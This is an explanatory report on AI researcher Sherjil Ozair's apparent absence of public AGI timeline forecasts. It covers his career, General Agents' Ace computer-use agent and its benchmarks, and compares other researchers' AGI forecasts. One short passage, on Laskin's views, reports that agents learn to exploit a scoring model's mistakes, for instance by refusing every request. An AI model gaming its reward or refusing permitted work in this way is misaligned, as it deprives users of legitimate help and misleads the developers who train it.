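# Sherjil Ozair's public statements on AGI timelines

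## Who Sherjil Ozair is and what he has said about AGI

Sherjil Ozair is a machine-learning researcher. He co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, worked at Google DeepMind and on Tesla's Autopilot, founded General Agents, and in 2025 joined Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company. A search of archived X posts, newsletters, news stories, podcast and conference material, and launch coverage, up to December 2026, found no dated forecast from him of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

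Ozair may well have made a public statement on AGI timelines that is hard to find. X shows little of an account's history to readers who are not logged in, web archives save posts haphazardly, and a podcast remark is easy to miss if nobody transcribed it.

### What would count as a forecast

In this report, AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is one person's estimate of when that will happen, given as a year, a range of years, or a probability that AGI will exist by some date. A dated forecast names both an event and a time or probability, so that someone can check it later. "AI is moving faster than I expected" is not a dated forecast because it gives no time or probability.

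Many statements fall in between. In a long safety paper published in April 2025, Google DeepMind said that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, as reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025). This claim names an event and a year, but "could plausibly" is compatible with a 10% chance or a 60% chance, so nobody will be able to show that the paper was wrong if 2031 comes without AGI. Some experts quoted at the time made the more basic objection that the concept of AGI is too vague for anyone to evaluate the date at all.

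The vagueness matters a lot in practice. For example, a hypothetical researcher might give two interviews in the same week. The first interviewer defines AGI as AI that can do any computer task, and she answers 2029. The second defines it as AI that can do any job, and she answers 2038, because rewiring an old house or lifting a patient out of bed requires robots that she expects to take much longer. If both answers appear in print without the definitions, she will seem to have pushed her timeline back by nine years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

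Richard Socher, a former Salesforce executive who runs an AI search company, offered two definitions of AGI in Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI*. The first is economic and requires AI to automate 80% of jobs, which he expected in three to five years. The second requires a system that learns as humans do and has human-level motor and visual intelligence as well as language and logic. He gave a different timeline for that one. The economic definition is much easier to meet than one that requires AI to do "any job", because it excludes the fifth of jobs that are hardest to automate.

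Companies that build software agents tend to favour definitions of general intelligence limited to work done on a computer. *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a set of notes to a podcast interview with David Luan of the startup Adept, quotes Adept's description of general intelligence as a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Misha Laskin of Reflection AI, another agent company, prefers the term "digital AGI", which Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* defines as AI systems with both breadth and depth of capabilities. It is hard to tell from that definition whether a system that cannot do physical tasks would qualify.

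Ozair's company was in the same business. If a remark of his about AGI does surface, the first question is whether he meant work done on a computer or all jobs.

### Career

Ozair came to the field from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, and was visiting the Université de Montréal from there when he worked on the 2014 paper. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a way of teaching a computer to produce new data, such as images, that resemble a set of examples. The method trains two neural networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into a fake sample, and a discriminator D looks at a sample x and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Both networks play for the same quantity:

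V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by distinguishing real data from fake more accurately, and adjusts the generator to lower V by producing data that the discriminator misclassifies as real. If the two networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator's best output is one half for every input. Ozair was the sixth of eight authors, and Ian Goodfellow was the first.

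He then took a doctorate at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. His Mila profile, *Sherjil Ozair*, lists him as an alumnus with publications from 2018 and 2019, but gives no date for the degree. The dates of his time at DeepMind and Tesla are also unconfirmed. In 2024 he founded General Agents with William Guss, a former OpenAI researcher, and in April 2025 the company released Ace, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the company's sale to Project Prometheus to June 2025, and PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents* reports that Ozair and a handful of colleagues moved to Prometheus. Both outlets were relaying reporting by *Wired*, so they count as one source. Prometheus became publicly known only in November 2025, when *The New York Times* reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that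 Bezos would be its co-chief executive (Lichtenberg, 2025).

Ozair's CV doesn't show when he expects AGI. Someone might start a computer-use company because they expect AGI in three years. But software that fills in forms and moves files between programs is worth money long before it is generally intelligent, so someone who expects AGI in thirty years might start one too. Selling the company to Bezos a year or so later is consistent with either timeline.

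The views of the people around him aren't good evidence of Ozair's own either. Adept explicitly tied its product to general intelligence, but that was the company's position. The DeepMind paper with the 2030 date appeared when Ozair was already running his own firm.

### His own words, in date order

The earliest relevant statements are in Ozair's research papers, and they concern the difficulty of research problems rather than when those problems would be solved. One paper he co-wrote for NeurIPS 2019, a major machine-learning conference, deals with state representation learning, which is a system's ability to work out the hidden factors that describe its surroundings, such as where the objects in a video game are. The abstract on Mila's page describes this ability as "crucial for building intelligent agents that can perform a wide variety of tasks", and describes learning it without rewards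 as "a challenging open problem". This commits Ozair and his co-authors to the view that something general agents would need was still missing in 2019, but not to any view of how long it would stay missing. Many papers on representation learning open with similar sentences, so this one is weak evidence of what he thought about AGI.

A second NeurIPS 2019 paper concerns mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, which researchers were using as a training signal for systems that learn without labels. A year earlier, Ozair had co-written a paper presenting a neural network that estimates mutual information, with an abstract that described the method as scaling linearly with the amount of data. According to the 2019 paper, however, establishing a tight lower bound on mutual information requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual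 information. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about the computation needed for each additional sample and the second is about how many samples you need. But the exponential growth is a serious problem for the approach. If the requirement grows as e^N, where N is the mutual information, then N = 10 requires about 22,000 samples and N = 20 about 485 million.

The abstract calls such methods "fundamentally limited" and gives video understanding and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as areas where the limit matters. The phrase is a criticism of one family of training methods, though out of context it could be read as doubt about the pace of AI. To address the limit, the paper replaces the usual measure of difference between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the Wasserstein distance. It reports substantially better results on tasks where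 the old methods learned incomplete representations. Neither the criticism nor the proposed fix supports an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Three of his posts on X turned up in the archive, and none is about AGI. The earlier material, from October 2023, is about linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information those activations contain.

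In November 2024, NeurIPS gave the GAN paper, which Ozair co-authored, its Test of Time award for work published ten years earlier. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, credited the paper with more than 85,000 citations and with inspiring a decade of research on generative models. The award was an obvious occasion for Ozair to say whether AI had progressed faster or slower over the decade than he expected, but searches in English and Chinese found no such retrospective from him. NeurIPS's *Test Of Time* lists Goodfellow and David Warde-Farley as the presenters of the award talk that December, so anything they said about the decade can't be taken as Ozair's view.

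The archive resumes in December 2025 with Ozair's post about an open model from the AI company Essential AI. No posts survive from General Agents' time as an independent company, from its founding to its sale, which is when a founder has the most reason to talk publicly about where AI is going. The December post also shows that he was still writing on X after moving to Prometheus.

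## General Agents, Ace and the progress of computer-use agents

Ozair's posts from his time running General Agents are missing, but some of the company's descriptions of its product survive. General Agents wrote on its website that its mission was to "liberate humanity from digital labor", as PYMNTS reported. The company argued that people were still filling in forms, copying information between programs and sending reports even though AI could already do this work.

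That was a claim about AI at the time, and about work the company described as needing "only minimal cognitive effort". Such work doesn't require AGI, but it does require agents that work, and in 2024 they mostly didn't. The best model that spring completed about 12% of the tasks in *OSWorld* (2024), a test of everyday computer work on which people scored about 72%. Ozair was therefore probably betting that agents would improve a lot within a few years, before the company's money ran out, but founding the company doesn't show much more than that.

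### How Ace worked

Ace received a written instruction and an image of the user's screen, and responded with mouse clicks and keystrokes. If the instruction was to change the number of adults on a travel booking to three, Ace had to output a position inside the correct button, which might be a square 32 pixels across on a 1,280-by-800-pixel screen. The click changed the screen, so Ace used a new image to choose its next action.

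An agent of this kind can in principle operate any program that a person can, because it needs no special connection to the program. OpenAI made the same argument in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), its announcement of the model behind Operator, which became Ace's main rival.

Ace came in two sizes, ace-control-small and ace-control-medium. General Agents described the models' architecture as VLA in a job posting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025). VLA usually stands for vision-language-action, and researchers mainly use such models to control robots, for example by turning camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Ace similarly turned screenshots and an instruction into mouse movements.

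Ozair explained the training himself when he answered questions in *Ace*, a Hacker News thread that the user huerne started. The company's training staff recorded their screens along with everything they did with the mouse and keyboard, and General Agents turned the recordings into data for behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate what people did. In its standard form, behaviour cloning takes an instruction g, the screen s at each step t, and the action a that the person took, and adjusts the model π to minimise

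L = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The loss L is small when the model gives a high probability to the actions that people took. If someone clicked "Save", the step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model had given that click a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it had given it 0.1. General Agents wrote on its launch page, *Ace*, that software specialists and experts in various fields had trained the agent on "over a million tasks".

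This method extends easily to obscure software. When a commenter asked about custom Java applications at a finance firm, Ozair replied that Ace suited such cases well, since staff only had to record themselves using the program. But the model also learns people's bad habits. Another commenter asked whether Ace would find the most efficient route through a task, given that people often take unnecessary steps, and got no answer in the archived thread. Pure behaviour cloning rewards the model for matching the recording, even if a shorter route exists. It also teaches the model little about recovering from errors that the people in the recordings never made.

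OpenAI trained Operator's model partly with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for succeeding in a way that no person demonstrated. General Agents may have used some reinforcement learning too, but Ozair didn't mention it.

### The company's click test

General Agents supported its claims for Ace with a test it built itself. The full version of the test, *showdown clicks*, has 5,679 left clicks people made while working on a Mac, and the company released 557 of them in March 2025. Each item consists of a screenshot, an instruction such as "click on reply", and a rectangle marking where a click would work. A model gets the item right if its click lands inside the rectangle. The company ran ten systems on the 557 items and measured how long each took to choose an action.

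| System | Correct clicks | Time per action (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ace-control-medium | 77.6% | 0.5 |
| ace-control-small | 72.9% | 0.3 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 64.3% | 6.4 |
| Molmo-72B | 54.8% | 6.6 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 54.4% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.7% | 9.7 |
| OmniParser V2 with GPT-4o | 51.7% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.4% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 2.5 |

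For most systems the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the larger Ace model's 13-point lead over Operator is too big to be luck. The larger Ace model was also about twelve times as fast as Operator, but the speed comparison is rougher because General Agents ran Ace on its own service and knew little about how busy the rivals' servers were.

The rivals' accuracy figures are also open to doubt. In *computer use evals are a mess*, the blogger andersonbcdefg ran the test on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, much smaller than the one in the table. It got 50% right, twice the score General Agents had published for the larger version. The main difference was the prompt. General Agents had offered the model several actions, including scrolling, dragging and typing, while the blogger allowed only clicking and asked for the answer in a format that suited the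 model. The blogger didn't accuse the company of cheating, and noted that it seemed to have adapted its prompt from Qwen's own examples. But if a new prompt can help one rival that much, some of Ace's lead over the others may also come from the prompts, since General Agents presumably knew how to prompt Ace well.

Even a perfectly fair click test would measure only a small part of the job. If a task takes ten clicks, each with a 77.6% chance of being right, and one wrong click ruins the task, the agent will finish about 8% of the time. Real agents should do better because they can sometimes notice and undo a mistake. They also need judgement, which a click test barely measures. A sceptic in huerne's thread pointed out that booking a trip means reading dozens of listings and weighing price, fees, location and amenities, not just clicking the first result.

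General Agents promised on the *Ace* launch page that with more resources "Ace will become more intelligent and capable", and included a chart of accuracy against training resources from 1x to 16x. This is the closest thing to a forecast in the company's surviving material, but it has no date. The chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step doubles the resources. Going from 1x to 16x takes four doublings, and another four would require 256x.

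### OSWorld scores since Ace's launch

OSWorld is a better guide to whether an agent can finish a job. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, with particular files and programs open. The agent reads an instruction, looks at screenshots, and uses the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes or runs out of steps, a script inspects the computer and returns a pass or a fail, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that people scored 72.36% in the original evaluation and the best model scored 12.24%.

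Someone in the Hacker News thread asked how Ace did on OSWorld, but no reply appears there, and no OSWorld score for Ace has turned up elsewhere. Scores for its rivals are available from OSWorld-Verified, which lists results the test's maintainers have checked. The earliest entries date from July 2025, three months after Ace's launch, but they include models that Ace had competed with. The figures below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list.

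| Date of result | Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The best score on the list is 90.2%, set in July 2026 by an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that can write code as well as click. Agents went from about half the human level to well above it in little more than a year, though the comparison is approximate because the human figure comes from the original 2024 test. If Ozair was betting on rapid progress in computer use, he was right, although he sold General Agents before most of that progress happened.

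Newer models also make better use of extra steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with a limit of 100 steps (35.6%) as with 50 (35.8%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 58.1% with 50 steps to 62.9% with 100. These are single runs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but an agent that can keep making progress after 50 steps is closer to doing a real job.

Most of the models at the top are general-purpose, whereas General Agents trained Ace specifically to use a computer. That makes the rise in scores somewhat more relevant to AGI, because the same models were improving at many other things. Specialised training still works, however. Holo3, a specialised model from the French startup H Company, beat every general-purpose model on the list when its result came out in April.

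### Long tasks and reliability

A typical OSWorld task takes an agent about 30 actions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder test of 108 longer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in paperwork for a student visa. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and agents take an average of 318 actions. An agent has to keep track of information from websites, files and messages over hundreds of steps, sometimes while that information changes.

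OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The partial score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reaches, and an average task has about 27. Full completion requires all of them. For example, an expense claim with every receipt attached but one wrong amount would earn most of the partial credit and still count as a failure.

Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a table of published results, has Claude Fable 5.1 in first place in late 2026, with a partial score of 77.9% but full completion of only 41.7%. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Without that run, the best full-completion score is 32.0%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. When the test came out in June 2026, the best configuration fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, so progress has been quick here too, but the strongest agents still fail to complete most of them.

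The failures seem to cluster in particular tasks. If Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in a thousand. It completed about two in five, so it must get some kinds of work entirely right and do badly on others. An employer could hand over the first kind now, provided someone can identify those tasks in advance.

Speed is less of an obstacle. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model reached a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%. Both times are shorter than the human median, although OpenAI simulated the delays and used only the part of the test that runs offline.

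An average score also doesn't show whether an agent will succeed at the same task every time. Yutori's list includes Simular's Agent S3, which, running on GPT-5, passed 62.6% of the original OSWorld tasks with one attempt at each, and 69.9% when the system made ten attempts and picked one. Extra attempts can only help if the agent sometimes fails at tasks it can do. This inconsistency might be fine when the agent writes a draft that somebody will read, but it's a serious problem when the agent makes a bank transfer.

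OSWorld also doesn't measure how the agent reached its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to decide whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The errors included actions unrelated to the subgoal and clicks in the wrong place, a year and a half after General Agents published its click test. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench*, agents on the longer tasks also forget constraints from the instructions, miss information that arrives partway through, and skip checking their work.

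These are weaknesses in work done entirely on a computer. An agent that overcame all of them could reasonably be called the "digital AGI" that some agent builders talk about. A high score on the original OSWorld is much weaker evidence of digital AGI, because most cognitive work involves longer and less well-defined problems than its 369 tasks.

### The sale to Prometheus

General Agents stayed independent for only about two months after Ace's launch. The June 2025 sale to Project Prometheus closed shortly after Ozair attended an AI event hosted by Vik Bajaj, Bezos's co-chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's account of *Wired*'s report of 26 November. The price is unknown, and *Wired* couldn't establish what Prometheus planned to do with Ace.

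SiliconANGLE guessed that Ace's robot-style architecture had attracted Prometheus and that industrial robots were probably one focus of the company. But in Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (June 2026), Bezos and Bajaj said they wanted to build an "artificial general engineer". By then the company had dropped "Project" from its name and employed around 150 people. It is working on the stages before production, such as prototyping, rather than building robots or automating factories. Bezos gave the example of a jet engine maker whose customer wants the same engine with 10% more thrust, which could take ten years. He hopes to make that kind of work at least ten times faster.

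The aim is narrower than AGI, although the phrase sounds similar, because a system that could redesign any engine and do nothing else would not match people across most cognitive work. Bezos and Bajaj also insisted that success would lead to more human engineers, and they wouldn't say when the first product would come out. They stated this aim themselves, and Ozair doesn't appear in the interview.

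They did acknowledge that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on. Ozair had faced a similar problem when General Agents started, because there was no ready-made collection of a million recorded computer tasks. Prometheus may have wanted him partly for his experience creating such data from scratch, whatever he thinks about AGI.

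## How other researchers' AGI forecasts compare

Two researchers with careers much like Ozair's have given forecasts for capable agents that are about eight years apart. Misha Laskin, who left Google DeepMind to found the agent company Reflection AI, expected them in about 2027, while Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, expected them in about 2035. Both were talking mainly about work done on a computer. Since people with such similar backgrounds can disagree this much, Ozair's background is a poor guide to his timeline.

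### Laskin and Karpathy

Laskin said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that "something that resembles a digital AGI" was three or so years away. The episode is undated, but a host calls "agents" the term of 2024, and Laskin counts GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, among the latest models. That puts his forecast at about 2027.

Laskin's definition of digital AGI requires both breadth, the ability to handle many kinds of task, and depth, the ability to complete a complicated one. In his view, the chatbots of 2024 had breadth, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had great depth at a single game. Depth is hard to achieve because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 318-step task (the average length on OSWorld 2.0) only about 4% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would have to get all but about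 one in 3,000 steps right.

Laskin's optimism came partly from AlphaGo. He said experts had thought AI was decades away from playing Go at their level, and DeepMind got there within months. But his own account of the technology weakens the comparison. A game of Go ends with a winner, so training always has a correct score. Office work has no equally reliable score, which Laskin called the fundamental problem for agents. Developers instead train a second model to score the results, and the agent learns to exploit that model's mistakes. For example, if the second model has only seen refusals that deserved a high score, the agent may learn to refuse every request.

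In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He meant agents you could hire like an employee or an intern, and he thought existing ones fell well short because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and couldn't remember what you told them. He estimated that fixing all this would take about ten years, based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong, not on a calculation. Ten years already counted as a long time, and Roytburg (2025), writing in *Fortune*, called the assessment "sobering".

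Computer use, one of the weaknesses on Karpathy's list, has improved a lot since the interview, as the OSWorld scores show. Learning on the job has improved less. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

Like Ozair, Karpathy once worked on an agent that uses a computer. In OpenAI's early years he built one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project was far too early. The agent learned by trial and error, but random clicking hardly ever completes a task, so it had almost no successes to learn from. Today's developers start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. Ace's training addressed the lack of successes in another way, by using recordings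 in which every click gives the model something to imitate.

Laskin's recipe is to train an agent by imitation until it is fairly good, then use reinforcement learning to make it reliable. Ozair described only the imitation part for Ace. His methods have a good deal in common with Laskin's and Karpathy's, but that doesn't show whether their timelines are similar. Laskin and Karpathy both think that agents need a language model first and reinforcement learning afterwards, yet they gave very different timelines.

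### Hassabis, Musk and LeCun

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Ozair's former employer DeepMind, ended his keynote at Google's 2026 I/O conference by saying that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder reports that he believes AGI is possible within five years, or by about 2031. That is a year later than the date in DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, but the difference is probably not meaningful, since "possible" is as loose as the paper's "could plausibly".

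Vinyals said that today's models couldn't yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, but that he would probably have called them AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. AI has since produced breakthroughs in at least one field, mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

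Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a date that made his forecast testable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. "Smarter than any human" isn't a precise standard, but models at the end of 2025 were still bad at many things that ordinary people find easy.

Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who works at AMI Labs, gives no date. He argues that today's language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, not having a lot of knowledge or skills. This test is hard to apply. A model that solves a problem no mathematician could solve hasn't memorised the answer, but it has trained on a great deal of mathematics. On a strict reading it therefore fails the test, though most mathematicians would fail for the same reason.

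| Person | Date of statement | What they meant | Forecast | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misha Laskin | 2024 | "Digital AGI": an agent with breadth and depth | About three years, so about 2027 | Not yet due; agents do well on short computer tasks and often fail long ones |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About ten years, so about 2035 | Not yet due; computer use has improved quickly |
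| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI, with no definition in The Decoder's report | Possible within five years, so by about 2031 | Not yet due; AI has solved major open problems in mathematics |
| Elon Musk | 2025 or earlier | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | Solving new problems without prior training | No date; current language models aren't intelligent | No date to check; AI's results in mathematics make his view harder to defend |

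### Why the dates don't line up

The forecasts use different definitions of AGI, so the forecast column doesn't rank researchers from optimist to pessimist. Laskin's forecast covers only work done on a computer. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, including physical work, and he calls leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession". He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. If he is right, an AI that did all such work perfectly would still fall far short of Richard Socher's economic test, which requires automating 80% of jobs.

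The title of Karpathy's interview puts AGI a decade away, but his ten years were for agents that work like employees. His own definition of AGI includes physical work, which he expects machines to take over some time after digital work, so AGI by that definition would come later than 2035. Definitions of "agent" also vary. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the interview, noted that he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day earlier, and that Karpathy was using a different definition.

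Karpathy also distinguished between doing a job's main task and doing the whole job, using radiology as his example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Computer vision did become very good at reading scans, but the profession kept growing because the job also involves patients and other messy work. Even in call centres, where the work is much more repetitive, Karpathy expected AI to take about 80% of the volume at first, with people handling the rest and supervising.

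One forecaster can also give different dates for different milestones. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives forecasts by Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo from November 2026. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. But his median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to come before or after that year. Quoting only one of these forecasts could make him sound either alarmed or relaxed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

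Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the earliest date. He said in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, according to *Nvidia says AGI is here, OpenAI says slow down* (Robinson, 2026). Huang and Hassabis were looking at the same generation of models, so most of the gap between Huang's "now" and Hassabis's "possibly by 2031" must come from what they mean by AGI.

Of these definitions, Laskin's is the closest to General Agents' stated mission, which concerned digital labour, so Laskin would be the natural person to compare Ozair with if Ozair ever gave a date. Until he does, it is unclear whether his timeline is shorter or longer than Laskin's, or whether he would accept the term "digital AGI".

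### Founders' incentives and track records

When Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of believing the hype of AI company bosses. Suspicion of the bosses' forecasts is reasonable, because a founder who says AGI is three years away will find it easier to raise money and hire people who want to be there when it happens. Laskin made his forecast on a venture capital firm's podcast, when his company was a few months old and recruiting.

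However, founders would tend to have short timelines even if none of them exaggerated, because someone who expects AGI in three years has a much stronger reason to quit a good job and start an AI company than someone who expects it in thirty. Laskin said that the short timeline was part of why he and his co-founder left DeepMind. Sceptics can have a stake too. LeCun is developing an alternative to today's language models, and his work looks more valuable if those models are a dead end.

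Karpathy had less at stake in his answer. He was running an AI education startup at the time. He joined Anthropic only in May 2026, to build a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on training, according to *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article about his denial that he had already left. The move doesn't show that he has shortened his timeline, but he will make his next forecast as an employee of a leading AI company.

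Accuracy is a better test of company leaders' forecasts than motive. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said six months, it was usually safe to assume six to 18.

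| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
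| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published its solution less than two years after the survey. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Ignoring Schmidt because of his ties to the industry would have made a forecast worse.

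AI Forecast Ledger's results are much less flattering. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one as correct. The site differs from Todd partly because it grades more strictly. If a chief executive says something will happen in six months and it takes twelve, the site records a miss, while Todd would call the prediction slightly optimistic. The site also picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably more extreme than average.

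But the correct prediction, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was also the only one about a test. Apart from Musk's, the misses were about real work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code, and agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts are far too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits Todd's results, where forecasters underestimated AI most on tests, and most were right that it wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. AGI, on most definitions, is closer to doing real work than to passing tests.

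Todd didn't score any forecasts of AGI itself, and his six-to-18-month rule may not hold over longer periods. If it did, Laskin's three-year forecast for digital AGI would become three to nine years, or 2027 to 2033, and Hassabis's five-year forecast would become five to 15 years, or 2031 to 2041. Those ranges include Karpathy's estimate for agents and Erdil's median for full automation, so this correction for optimism would remove much of the apparent disagreement.

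*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many people considered this forecast wild. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress so far was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

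The parts of these forecasts that nobody can check yet may be the harder ones. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the group relies on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else. Sceptics of short timelines have long argued that progress in other fields must wait for data that is slow to collect. Ozair now works in one such field, manufacturing, where Prometheus has no ready supply of data to train on.
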